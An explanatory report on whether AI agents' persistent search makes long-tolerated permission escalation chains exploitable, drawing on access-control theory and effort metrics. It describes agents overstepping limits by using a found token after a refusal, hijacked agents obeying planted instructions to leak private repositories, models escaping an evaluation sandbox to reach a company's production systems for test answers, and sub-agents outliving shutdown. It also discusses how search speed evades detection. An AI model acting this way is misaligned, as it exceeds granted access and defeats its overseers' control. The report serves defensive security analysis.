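# Whether persistent search by AI agents makes long-tolerated permission chains exploitable

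## The claim and the terms it depends on

In a large organisation's computer systems, thousands of accounts, some belonging to people and some to programs, hold rights over files, databases and other accounts. Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who holds which rights. One persistent difficulty is that rights combine. For example, an account with few rights may be able to read a file containing a password to something much more important.

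Security staff often leave such combinations in place. One explanation is that human attackers rarely found the long or obscure ones, so leaving them did little harm. Organisations have now begun to give accounts to AI agents, programs built on a language model that can keep searching a system for as long as somebody pays for the computing. The claim is that persistent search removes this protection, so whoever gives an agent an account should restrict it based on everything the account can lead to, rather than on what an attacker would probably find.

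### Permissions, credentials and agents

A *permission* is a right to perform one kind of action on one resource, such as reading a file or changing a group. A program uses its permissions by presenting a credential, which is a key, token or account. An *agent credential* is one that an AI agent acts under. One credential can carry many permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a service where programmers store code, with an older type of access token. To summarise the open issues of one repository (a project's store of code), the assistant needs two tools, both read-only. The token lets it use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access.

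*Authority* is broader than permission. It covers everything a party can bring about, directly or through a series of permitted actions and other parties' behaviour. The argument depends on the difference between the two.

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model receives a task and a list of tools, and writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request under the agent's credential and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next request. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe much the same cycle and note that the exchange between agent and model can repeat many times.

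Because of the loop, anything the agent reads can change what it does next, including text a stranger wrote. The agent also treats a refusal or an error as one more result to read. The news site IT-Online, reporting the views of Nicolas Blank of the firm NBConsult, contrasts a conventional script, which follows a fixed sequence, with an agent, which can find another route when the obvious one fails. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic used a loop of this kind to test one of its models on software flaws. The model read a program's code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated these steps until it had a flaw to report or concluded that there was none.

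Persistence is fairly easy to achieve in such a set-up because agents don't tire, though money and time still limit their search. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper about using agents for defence, lists "cognitive stamina" among their properties, meaning that they examine every item equally closely without fatigue.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, A, that is allowed to read a repository, R. An old file in R contains a deployment token, T, which gives control of a build service, B. B turns code into running software and can run jobs as the production administrator, P, a role with control over the company's live systems. Call this chain the token route.

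There is also a route through a ticket system, S, where staff file requests and report problems. A is allowed to comment in S. Another team's automation, H, acts on tickets and can change who holds the role P.

```
Token route:    A → R → T → B → P
Ticket route:   A → S → H → P
```

The diagram is a small *permission graph*. Its points are accounts and resources, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first gives control of, or access to, the second. An *escalation chain* is a series of arrows that leads from a weaker position to a stronger one. The token route is a chain of four arrows, and the ticket route is a chain of three. A *latent path* is an escalation chain that works but that nobody is known to have used. If T had expired, the token route would not work, so it would not be a latent path.

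An ordinary access review would probably miss both routes. Help Net Security's *Why CISOs should rethink identity risk through attack paths* distinguishes access graphs, which show who has access to what and are often used for audits, from attack graphs, which show how someone could chain identities, sessions and permissions together. The permission graph is an attack graph. Commercial tools build such graphs from real configurations. The tool described in SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* evaluates a cloud customer's policies and trust relationships together and shows the routes they allow.

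Real systems can contain chains similar to both routes. SpecterOps' *Mythos, Machine-Speed Exploitation, and the Growing Importance of Identity Attack Paths* (2026), by its chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, describes a chain nearly the same as the token route. It runs from a developer's compromised machine to source control, then to influence over automated workflows, a cloud role, and finally production systems. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes a counterpart to H in the ticket route: a user with few rights may be able to call on an agent that reaches another service under the identity of whoever built it. SpecterOps sells the mapping software, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check these descriptions of how a system can be set up against their own system.

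On the token route, A can present T to B without help once it has read T. To get from S to P by the ticket route, though, A needs H to respond to a comment by changing who holds the role. Whether H would do that depends on how the other team built it, which a list of permissions doesn't show.

### Why least privilege does not already cover it

The standard advice in access control is *least privilege*, the principle that a user or program should work with only the permissions its job requires. It goes back to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ties the minimum to the current task and context, so that it changes as the task evolves. This standard is hard to apply. Booth and colleagues at NIST list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment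 which actions it will need.

Yet A could meet the standard, at least in its usual form. If A's job is to repair the code in R and report progress in S, it needs permission to read R and comment in S. A reviewer who checked those two permissions would have no reason to remove either, and A would still have two routes to P.

Some recent work on agents starts from this problem. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) observes that each permission in a chain may look innocuous while the whole chain creates a risk that a permission-by-permission review does not capture. It adds that an agent's reach can depend on the actions of other agents it can influence, which is how the ticket route works. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for something similar, a sequence of tool calls, each authorised, whose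 combined effect exceeds the intended scope without requiring a software flaw. The ticket route fits that definition well, but the token route fits it less neatly because nobody ever decided that A should have T, even though B will accept T from A.

### The argument in five steps

The argument's conclusion is about the *limit*, the standard an organisation uses to decide, before it issues a credential, what that credential may be allowed to reach. This standard could be either reachability or practical exploitability. *Reachability* is whether any escalation chain leads from the credential to a target, however long or obscure. *Practical exploitability* is how likely a particular searcher is to find and complete a chain, given its time, skill and risk of detection.

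1. Escalation chains of this kind are common in large systems.
2. Organisations tolerated them because people rarely found them.
3. AI agents find them.
4. Agents, or whoever steers them, will use them.
5. So reachability, and not practical exploitability, should be the limit.

In the example, P is reachable from A by the token route if T works, however old the file is. A company that used reachability as its limit, with P off limits to A, would have to break the chain somewhere before giving A its credential. A company that used practical exploitability would first estimate how likely A is to open the file and reach P before somebody notices. If the chance seemed small enough, it could issue the credential and leave the chain in place.

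Steps 1 to 4 are empirical claims. Someone could count chains, or measure what agents find and what they then do, and each claim may well be true of some systems but not others. Step 2 is harder to test because it is about why people did not do something.

The closest published wording to steps 2 and 3 is probably in *AI Agents Found the Identity Shortcuts Now Enterprises Need to Close Them*, from Orchid Security, another vendor, which says that exploiting neglected accounts and excess permissions "usually required a human to find the access path". Two other sources explain the tolerance differently. *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, from Oso, also a vendor, attributes it to human judgement and slowness, saying that employees with far too much access mostly left it alone and could do only so much in a working day. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture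 for AI Agents* (2026) says that organisations settled for broad roles because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task.

The argument depends on which of these explanations is right. If chains survived because they were hard to find, a better searcher removes that protection, as the argument requires. If employees held back out of judgement, the argument depends mainly on step 4, and an agent that reliably left T alone would restore much of the earlier protection. If chains survived because resetting permissions was laborious, their survival is no evidence that obscurity protected anyone.

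Step 5 is a judgement about acceptable risk that doesn't follow from the four factual claims alone. Someone could accept all four and conclude only that the old estimates of practical exploitability are too low. This is roughly Atkinson's position. He holds that AI makes existing paths more dangerous without creating new ones, and that a reachable path to something valuable "deserves to be treated as more likely to be exercised", which is still a claim about degree. Carlini and colleagues, who write about software defences rather than permissions, are similarly careful. They say that protections that work mainly by friction "may become considerably weaker" against attackers with such models, while hard barriers remain important. Any protection an obscure chain has comes from friction, so the comparison supports the argument, but protection that is "considerably weaker" still has some value.

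Making reachability the limit also requires a judgment about how much damage P could do in the wrong hands and how much useful work the company would give up by closing the routes. A bank and a small design studio could agree on every fact in steps 1 to 4 and reasonably set different limits.

### Three cases

"Agents" in steps 3 and 4 can mean an outsider's agent, an organisation's own agent under an outsider's influence, or an organisation's own agent going too far by itself. People often fail to distinguish these. Oso, for example, lists two incidents under one heading: an outage that it blames on a company's own coding agent, and an attack on roughly thirty organisations by a state-sponsored group using an AI agent. The two incidents bear on different steps.

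Step 4 needs hardly any defence when an outsider attacks with an AI agent, since the outsider intends to reach something like P. Evidence on step 3 is also easiest to find for this case. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, concluded from tests on simulated networks that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, once it has network access, can by itself attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, though the simulations were easier than real environments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out two months before that model, found that AI had so far mostly sped up or scaled existing methods of attack. This finding does not lessen the concern here, which is that agents can follow existing chains faster.

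Outside attacks support the conclusion less well, because the company never issued the outsider's agent a credential. A stricter limit on A does nothing to stop an intruder who starts from an employee's laptop, whereas deleting T from R helps against everyone who can read R. This evidence therefore supports cleaning up the permission graph for all accounts, but gives no reason to treat agent credentials differently.

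A hijack is different because the chain starts from the agent's own credential. An outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a ticket, and the agent follows them. The agent pursues the outsider's goal with access the company gave it, so the limit on A's credential is directly relevant. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of a malicious instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent already had permission to read those repositories, so the report is evidence that outsiders can steer agents, but not that a steered agent will work out a four-arrow chain.

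Overstepping involves no outsider. A is trying to finish a repair, meets a refusal, comes across T, and uses it because it works. A has to find the chain without being asked to look for one, and then use it without anyone wanting it to, so steps 3 and 4 are both harder to establish than in the other cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) provides some evidence on willingness. Telling models how much privilege each tool carried made them slower to pick an over-privileged one, but most still turned to it after trying the standard tools. However, those models had the powerful tools from the start and did not have to search for them.

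Some incidents fit none of this very well. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, relayed by IT-Online, its own models got out of the test environment during an evaluation of their skill at cyberattacks and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to the test. No outsider was steering them, but the exercise was about attacking systems, so the incident is better evidence of what agents can find than of what a coding agent will do in ordinary use.

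## What an agent's credential can reach

A company that wants to use reachability as its limit must be able to work out what a credential reaches. It starts by listing everything the credential holds directly, then adds whatever each item gives control of or access to. It repeats this for the new items until a round adds nothing. A target is reachable if it is on the final list.

```
K₀   = everything the credential holds directly
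Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ plus everything that some item in Kₙ yields
Stop when Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ
```

The list only grows, and a company has a finite number of accounts and resources, so the procedure always ends. Each item counts only toward the round in which it first appears.

"Reachable" has two other common meanings in computing. Network engineers call a machine reachable if data can travel to it, and people who assess software flaws call a piece of code reachable if the program ever runs it. Neither determines what a credential can reach. The coding agent, A, may be able to connect to the build service, B, without holding anything B will accept. But A does need to be able to connect to B to use the deployment token, T. When a step needs two things like this, the analyst adds B to the list in the first round where the list contains both. We assume below that A can connect to B.

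### Three scopes

The result for A depends on whose actions count. In the narrowest scope, only the permissions A holds directly count, so A can read the repository, R, and comment in the ticket system, S. Listing these permissions takes no rounds.

A wider scope adds everything A can gain by its own actions, including the token route to the production administrator, P. Using B counts as A's own action because B carries out instructions from whoever holds T.

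The widest scope adds what A can gain if other parties act on its input. The ticket route appears only in this scope, because it depends on the other team's automation, H.

| Round | A acts alone | Others may act on A's input |
|---|---|---|
| Start | R, S | R, S |
| 1 | R, S, T | R, S, T, H |
| 2 | R, S, T, B | R, S, T, H, B, P |
| 3 | R, S, T, B, P | no change |
| 4 | no change | |

Having H on the list means that A may be able to get H to act. It doesn't mean that A holds H's credential.

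The choice of scope can change the result, even though P ends up on both lists here. Suppose T has expired. If A acts alone, the procedure stops at R, S and a useless T, without reaching P. If others may act on A's input, P still appears in round 2. A company that cleaned up the old file and checked only A's own actions would wrongly conclude that it had protected P.

SpecterOps describes another chain that the procedure would uncover. An automated identity in a development account cannot administer production, but it can modify a small cloud program that runs under a stronger role. That role can take on a deployment role in another account, which can eventually reach production. No single policy gives the development account access to production. SpecterOps presents this as a representative scenario, not a recorded incident.

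T needs more care than the other items because it is information. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) treats access to data as limited by knowledge rather than permission, so anyone who can work out a private key has it. The company's access records show that A may read R, but they don't show that R contains T, so somebody has to look inside the files to draw that arrow.

A may also keep what it has read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a stored result can outlast an agent's access to the source. If A has already copied T, revoking its permission to read R does not block the token route, so the starting list must include whatever A has stored.

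### Permission and authority

The narrowest scope corresponds to permission and the widest to authority. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the distinction with Alice, Bob and a password file. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not, but she sends him copies of the text, so he has authority to read it. His authority depends partly on the permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and partly on what Alice does.

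A graph shows the arrangement, but it doesn't show what Alice will do. This leaves an analyst with two ways to put an upper bound on Bob's authority. A graph-only bound assumes that every program will do anything its permissions allow. A behaviour-based bound also uses what the analyst knows about how some of the programs behave. Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), puts them in order, with each set containing the one before it:

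```
actual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ graph-only bound
```

Nobody can calculate actual authority in general, because it depends on everything the programs will do. If P is missing from either bound, A has no authority over P by any route the model covers. Otherwise, A may have authority over P. The graph-only bound is easy to compute, but it leaves more cases uncertain, so a company that relies on it will reject some safe arrangements.

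Suppose H changes who holds P only after a named manager approves the change in a separate system that A cannot touch. The graph still has all its arrows, so the graph-only bound still includes P through the ticket route. A behaviour-based bound can exclude that route if the check works and the manager doesn't rely on A's claims when approving changes.

Miller and Shapiro thought their field had gone wrong by overlooking this difference. Researchers who looked only at graphs claimed to have proved that access could not be revoked in capability systems, where holding an unforgeable reference to something is what gives access to it. Programmers had been revoking access in such systems for years. Miller describes one method, Redell's caretaker, in which Alice gives Bob a forwarding program instead of direct access to Carol, and keeps a switch that stops the forwarding. After Alice uses the switch,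 the graph still contains a path from Bob to Carol, but Bob's messages no longer get through.

A drawback of using a graph-only bound as the limit is that a company could put a well-built guard between A and B without changing the limit.

How far a guard can be trusted depends on what kind of system it is, and H might itself be an AI agent. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation among agents, compares predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action, given arbitrary input, to the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar result for a language model coupled to a general computer. They add that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together.

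These are worst-case results, covering every possible agent and input. *SoK* concludes that nobody can quantify the risk beforehand, but that doesn't follow, because testing can still estimate how often H misbehaves. Such an estimate doesn't put a bound on what H might do. If H is a language model, it is safest to assume that it may do anything its permissions allow, which is the graph-only assumption again. An ordinary program around the model, such as the approval check, can still justify a tighter bound.

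Miller defined permission and authority informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later used a small programming language to propose formal definitions of both terms and their bounds.

### Why cooperation changes the answer

The take-grant model makes the role of other parties exact. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave an early analysis of it. The model is a graph with active points, such as users and programs, and passive ones, such as files. Each arrow carries one or more rights, and active points can change the graph by four rules:

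- **Take:** if X has the *take* right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y holds.
- **Grant:** if X has the *grant* right over Y, X can give Y any right that X holds.
- **Create:** X can create a new point and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** X can give up rights that it holds.

Suppose H holds a right over P, and A wants it. In one version of the graph, A has the take right over H, so A can take the right over P without H's consent. In another version, the only arrow besides the one from H to P runs from H to A and carries the grant right, so A can get the right over P only if H grants it.

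*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) defines two tests. "Can share" is true if some sequence of moves, by anyone, ends with point A holding a given right. "Can steal" is true if A can get the right even when its original owners never grant it away. Snyder proved that if A is an active point that doesn't already hold the right, theft is possible exactly when A can acquire the take right over some owner.

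Snyder does not count it as theft when the owner grants the right itself, because an owner who gives a right away and then complains of theft would "strain credibility". An owner can still contribute to a theft in other ways, and Snyder notes that it could be "duped" into doing so.

That reasoning suits people better than it suits H. On the ticket route, H owns the right to change who holds P, and the danger is that something in a ticket will lead H to use that right on A's behalf. Under Snyder's definition this would be sharing, not theft, so a company that tested only for theft would miss it. The full-cooperation test is therefore the right one for automation that acts on other people's text.

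Full cooperation is a very pessimistic assumption, however. Some human administrator can always give A the role P, so if every employee counts as willing, almost everything is reachable and the test is useless. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) addresses this problem by deleting "reliable" parties, those the owner trusts not to pass the right on, from the model before testing. For the widest scope, the company therefore has to write down whom it trusts. An administrator who checks each request might belong on that list, but H belongs there only if somebody has examined what it does with a comment from A.

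Snyder also counts the parties that must act, an approach that falls between assuming a single actor and assuming that everyone cooperates. The smallest number of parties is the length of a shortest path through a second graph built from the first. In the running example, the token route needs one party, A, and the ticket route needs two. A chain that required five teams' programs to respond in just the wrong way would also count as reachable, but most security staff would want to know that it needed all five.

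Information can spread in a similar way without any right changing hands. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* gives separate rules for this, such as one party reading a file and writing its contents where another can see them. In his model, learning what is in a file never creates a right, but learning a token effectively gives the reader the access it grants. If another program copied T into a ticket that A could read, A would gain control of B without ever opening R.

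The take-grant model is too coarse for most real systems. Dacier and Deswarte object in *Privilege Graph* (1994) that it can't restrict what a party grants, so sharing is all or nothing. In their alternative, each point is a set of privileges, and an arrow from one set to another means that anyone who can acquire the first can acquire the second. Finding out what a user can gain then means searching for a path, as it does in this report's permission graph.

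### What a computer can work out

A computer searching a fixed graph needs to examine each point and arrow at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Commercial mapping tools such as BloodHound depend on such searches being manageable.

To study the general problem, Harrison and colleagues represent a system as a table with a row for each active party, a column for each resource, and the rights in the cells. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys parties and resources. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before.

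The proof uses a permission system to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape is a party, and the symbol in it is a right that the party holds over itself. Ownership links each cell to the next. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another party. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. No general method can predict whether every machine will do so, so none can predict for every permission system whether a given right will appear.

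The proof needs creation to supply the endless tape. Without creation, the number of possible tables is finite, so an algorithm can always get an answer. But Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is still complete for polynomial space, so the time needed can probably grow exponentially.

Search is quick on a fixed graph, but it can take longer when commands can take rights away. Suppose an account can hold either the right to write a change or the right to approve it, and loses one on gaining the other. A chain that needs both at once will fail, although the account can get each separately. To detect this, an exact method may have to consider combinations of rights, and each extra right can double the number of combinations.

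The procedure at the start of this section avoids the difficulty by never removing anything from its list. It would list both rights and report the chain as possible, so it is quick but can report chains that can't happen. Removals are easy to mishandle in proofs too. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found that the 1976 paper's proof about systems whose commands each perform one operation wrongly assumed that removals made no difference. The main undecidability theorem doesn't rest on that proof.

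The theorem shows that it is possible, and in Miller and Shapiro's words "depressingly easy", to design rules that no algorithm can check. They say it is commonly misunderstood to mean that no permission system can be checked, but researchers have proved at least three protection systems checkable. Take-grant, for example, allows unlimited creation and still has a test that runs in time proportional to the size of the graph. A new point in that model starts with no rights over anything else, so creating one gives its creator no new rights over existing points.

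### Agents that can create accounts or other agents

If A can create accounts or start other agents, the permission graph can change, and a search of the current graph may miss chains that form later. Whether the company can still get a dependable answer depends on its rules for creating accounts and agents.

Bishop describes a class of systems that stay checkable as long as a child never has more rights than its parent and types of party do not create one another in a circle. For agents, the second restriction could mean that a planning agent may start worker agents but a worker may not start a planner. Allowing circles can make safety undecidable again. *The safety problem in access control*, a reading list by Ravi Sandhu, includes his 1992 proof of this for one such model with "cyclic creates".

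Some existing software enforces a rule close to the restriction on rights. According to *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, lets users create a role only with permissions they already hold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a stricter rule for agents, under which permissions narrow at each handover and no agent delegates more authority than it currently has.

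Where such a rule holds, the company can treat A and all its possible descendants as one point with A's rights. This works only if other systems give new accounts no further rights. If every new account automatically joined a staff group that could read the payroll, A could reach the payroll by creating an account, even if it gave that account no rights. The analyst would then need to draw an arrow from A's permission to create accounts to everything a new account receives.

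SpecterOps warns that someone who compromises a single agent "blueprint", a template for agent identities in Microsoft's identity service, may inherit every identity created from it. Permission to edit a blueprint can therefore give access to many agents, including some that don't exist yet.

Permission to change the access rules is harder to contain. *When Answering Is Administering* contrasts older access systems, which separate the right to use a role from the right to assign it, with coding agents, where the right to answer a permission prompt implicitly includes the power to change the policy. If A, or a program A can influence, can answer those prompts, the list of what A can reach must include the policy and anything a changed policy could allow.

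Sub-agents may also keep running, unseen, after somebody shuts down their supervisor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this problem and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. Until the signal reaches them, a company that cancels A's credential still has to count everything A's sub-agents can reach.

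## What makes a reachable path hard to exploit

The list of what the coding agent, A, can reach includes the production administrator, P, whether the deployment token, T, is in a file that new staff read in their first week or in a nine-year-old file with a misleading name. In practice, the path is much harder to exploit in the second case.

To complete the token route, A has to notice the token in the old file and realize that the build service, B, might accept it. Each attempt takes time, and some take skill. An attempt can fail even when the idea is right, perhaps because B is offline. Somebody may detect the search and stop it. A must also be willing to continue after dozens of failed attempts.

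Ortalo and Deswarte divide the difficulty differently in *Quantitative Evaluation of Information System Security*, which models a bank branch with about 30 employees. They combine four factors from an evaluation manual (expertise, collusion, time and equipment) into one effort value for each step. Collusion matters on the ticket route, where A needs another team's automation, H, to act.

In *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, Wang, Islam and colleagues score each step by the fraction of attackers who can and will take it. They multiply these fractions along a chain, which assumes that the steps are independent. If half of all attackers can and will take each of four steps, multiplying gives about 6% who complete the chain, but the actual figure is 50% if it is the same half at every step. Extra steps therefore add little protection when they all require the same abilities.

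### How long the search takes

Suppose, for illustration, that A has 39 candidates to try at each of the four steps on the token route, and only one works at each step. A tries them in random order without repeating any, so the right one is equally likely to come anywhere from 1st to 39th. A therefore needs 20 attempts per step on average.

If A can see at each step whether an attempt worked, it needs 4 × 20 = 80 attempts on average. At 15 minutes each, a plausible pace for a person, this takes 20 hours. At 30 seconds each, it takes 40 minutes.

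If A gets no feedback until the end, it has to try whole combinations of four candidates, and there are 39⁴ = 2,313,441 of these. Counting each combination as one attempt, it needs about 1.16 million attempts on average. The table also includes a case in which A gets feedback after every second step, so it has to search two sets of 1,521 pairs.

| When A learns whether it has succeeded | Expected attempts | At 15 minutes each | At 30 seconds each |
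|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 80 | 20 hours | 40 minutes |
| After every second step | 1,522 | 16 days | 13 hours |
| Only at the end | 1.16 million | 33 years | 400 days |

Whether a chain's length protects P depends mainly on feedback. A fifth step would add 20 attempts if there is feedback at every step, but would multiply the number of combinations by 39 if there is none.

A flaw in home Wi-Fi routers shows how large this effect can be. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) warned that an attacker could tell when the first half of an eight-digit PIN was right. SANS Internet Storm Center calculated that this cut the search from 100 million attempts to 11,000. Many of the routers also had no proper limit on failed guesses.

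Escalation chains usually give feedback at every step, because each successful step gives the searcher something new to use. When A opens the right file, T appears in the text A is working from. When A presents T, B accepts or refuses it. The ticket route may give less feedback. If H responds to a comment by changing something A can't see, A may not know which comment worked, or whether any did.

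Feedback can also mislead A, because a step may succeed without leading to P. Suppose each of the first three steps has one such false lead among its 39 candidates, and A tries 39 further candidates at a false lead before turning back. A has an even chance of trying each false lead before the right candidate, so the false leads add 3 × ½ × 39, or about 59 attempts. The expected total rises from 80 to about 139 attempts, which still take only about 70 minutes at 30 seconds each.

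The number of attempts a searcher is willing to make has a larger effect. With feedback at every step and no false leads, a searcher who gives up after 40 attempts completes the route only about 4% of the time, while one willing to make 120 completes it about 96% of the time. Those limits amount to 10 and 30 hours of mostly fruitless work for a person who takes 15 minutes per attempt, but only 20 minutes and an hour for an agent that takes 30 seconds.

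Searching faster doesn't shorten every step. *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche, 1996) treats time and effort as separate quantities because some attacks take little work but a long wait. If each attempt at a step has to wait for a nightly job, 20 consecutive attempts take 20 nights, however fast A is. If A can prepare all 39 candidates together, it waits only one night.

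The 15 minutes and 30 seconds are assumptions, and real attempts vary widely. How quickly and how well agents search in practice has to be measured.

### The chance of being stopped

Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of leading somebody to stop A. A then has about a 45% chance (0.99⁸⁰) of making 80 attempts without being stopped. If the chance of being stopped is 5% per attempt, A's chance of making all 80 falls below 2%.

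Since 80 is an average, some searches finish sooner and run less risk. Accounting for every possible search length raises the two results slightly, to about 46% and 3%.

Speed alone makes no difference to this calculation. A person and an agent who make the same 80 attempts run the same risk, even if the agent finishes in 40 minutes and the person takes 20 hours. Skill lowers the risk, because a searcher who guesses better needs fewer attempts. If A needed only 5 attempts per step instead of 20, its chance of finishing 20 attempts would be about 82% at a 1% risk per attempt and 36% at a 5% risk.

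Speed matters when the risk of being caught depends on how long the search lasts. If staff have a 10% chance of noticing and stopping the search in each hour, a 20-hour search escapes them about 12% of the time, and a 40-minute search about 93% of the time. A company that reviews its logs once a day is in a similar position, because a fast agent could finish between two reviews.

A fast search can also be easier to detect. Eighty failed attempts in 40 minutes may set off an alarm that the same 80 attempts spread over several days would not.

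The risk probably also differs between steps. A has permission to read the repository, R, so opening 39 files there may look like ordinary work, but presenting the wrong token to B produces a refusal that a monitoring system can record. If only the 40 attempts expected at the last two steps carry the 5% risk, A gets through them about 13% of the time.

A record of the search helps only if somebody acts on it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, discuss recording a compromise instead of preventing it. For example, if the owner of a battle plan knows it was stolen, he can draw up another. They doubt that this would work well in computers, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the records. A log that A could edit after reaching P would have this weakness.

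Good figures for the chance of detection are hard to find. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview did not include simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time response, which AISI left for future work. The 1% and 5% used here are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own.

### Mean effort to security failure

Real graphs contain many chains, and a searcher who gets stuck on one may switch to another. In the 1990s a group at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, developed ways to measure the combined difficulty of such chains, using Dacier and Deswarte's privilege graph, whose points are sets of privileges. Their main measure, *mean effort to security failure* (METF), is the average effort an attacker spends before reaching a target.

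In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche give each step a success rate, λ (lambda). The chance of completing the step rises with the effort spent on it, and the average effort needed is 1/λ.

```
Chance of completing a step within effort e:   P(e) = 1 − exp(−λe)

Eₖ    = 1 ÷ (sum of the rates of all steps open in state k)
Pₖᵢ   = λₖᵢ × Eₖ
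METFₖ = Eₖ + sum over next states i of (Pₖᵢ × METFᵢ)
```

A state is the set of privileges the attacker has gained. Eₖ is the average effort before one of the steps available in state k succeeds, and Pₖᵢ is the chance that the step leading to state i succeeds first. METF is zero once the attacker reaches the target. For a single chain, the formula adds up the average effort of each step. With an average of 20 attempts per step, the token route again takes 80 attempts on average.

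The number of steps is a poor guide to METF. In an example from Dacier and colleagues, who measured time instead of effort, a user could reach an account directly in one week on average, or by a route with six steps, most of them very easy. With all the routes available, the average fell to about 0.3 weeks, mainly because of the six-step route. Several hard routes together can also make a target easier to reach than any one of them would. In the same example, every route between two other users took more than four weeks, but the average time with all of them available was about two.

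METF also depends on what the attacker does with unused options. Ortalo and colleagues compare two types of attacker:

- A *total-memory* attacker considers every option found so far, including those left untried at earlier points.
- A *memoryless* attacker considers only the options that open up from the newest point, and never goes back.

They also calculate the effort along the shortest route, the one with the lowest total effort. They consider this an unrealistic model of an attacker, because nobody could choose the shortest route without already knowing the whole graph. This objection is weaker for an agent that can read a company's configuration files, since these may describe much of the graph.

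### What happens when a path is added

An extra path might seem certain to make a target easier to reach, but the measures don't all respond that way. Suppose the only route to a target has two steps, each taking 10 units of effort on average. The company then accidentally opens a second route, whose first step also takes 10 units. The formulas give these results:

| Measure | Original route only | New route's second step takes 10 | New route's second step takes 90 |
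|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| METF, total memory | 20 | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| METF, memoryless | 20 | 15 | 55 |

The total-memory result falls in both cases, but the memoryless result rises to 55 when the new route has a hard second step, even though the original route is no harder than before. Half the time, the memoryless attacker completes the new route's easy first step before the original route's, and must then complete the 90-unit second step. Ortalo and colleagues show that in a graph like this one, the memoryless result falls only if the new route's second step takes less effort than the entire original route.

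The last column of the table is a counterexample to their further claim that the shortest route always contributes most to METF because the attacker is more likely to choose it. Of the column's 55 units, 45 come from the hard step on the longer route. A memoryless attacker tends to choose an easy first step, whatever comes after it.

In the table, memory never increases the effort, and Ortalo and colleagues state that this holds for any graph. But the result depends on how they count effort. Dacier and colleagues compare the attacker to somebody in a maze of locked rooms who can work on several locks at once. The waiting times for different locks are not added together, so an extra option adds no effort.

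Memory can, however, slow an agent that makes one attempt at a time. Suppose A has reached a point where one of 39 new candidates works, but it also remembers 39 old candidates that lead nowhere. If A tries all 78 in random order, it needs 39.5 attempts on average to find the one that works. An agent that had forgotten the old candidates would need 20. But memory would be essential if all the new candidates were dead ends and one of the old ones worked.

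A probably resembles the total-memory attacker more closely, because its loop can keep earlier results in the text that the model works from. But unless somebody runs several copies of A, it must divide its attempts among the options it remembers, so the formula for total memory would understate the effort A needs.

Wang and colleagues' measure avoids the odd result for memoryless attackers because it doesn't model an attacker's successive choices, so an extra path can never divert anyone from an easier one. If attackers can satisfy a condition in either of two independent ways, with chances of success p₁ and p₂, the combined chance is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. In the paper's example, adding a way with a chance of 0.1 to one with a chance of 0.72 raises the total to 0.748.

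### Thirteen months of monitoring

Ortalo and colleagues tried their measures on a working computer system with about 700 users and more than 100 workstations. From June 1995 to the end of July 1996, their software checked the system every day for 13 common types of weakness, such as guessable passwords and files that the wrong people could change, and produced 385 graphs. The researchers didn't ask users to fix anything, because they wanted to see how the measures responded to ordinary changes.

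They studied paths to *root*, the account with full control of a Unix system, and to the group of system administrators. Both searches started from the rights that any registered user had. They assigned each step one of four success rates, each a tenth of the one before.

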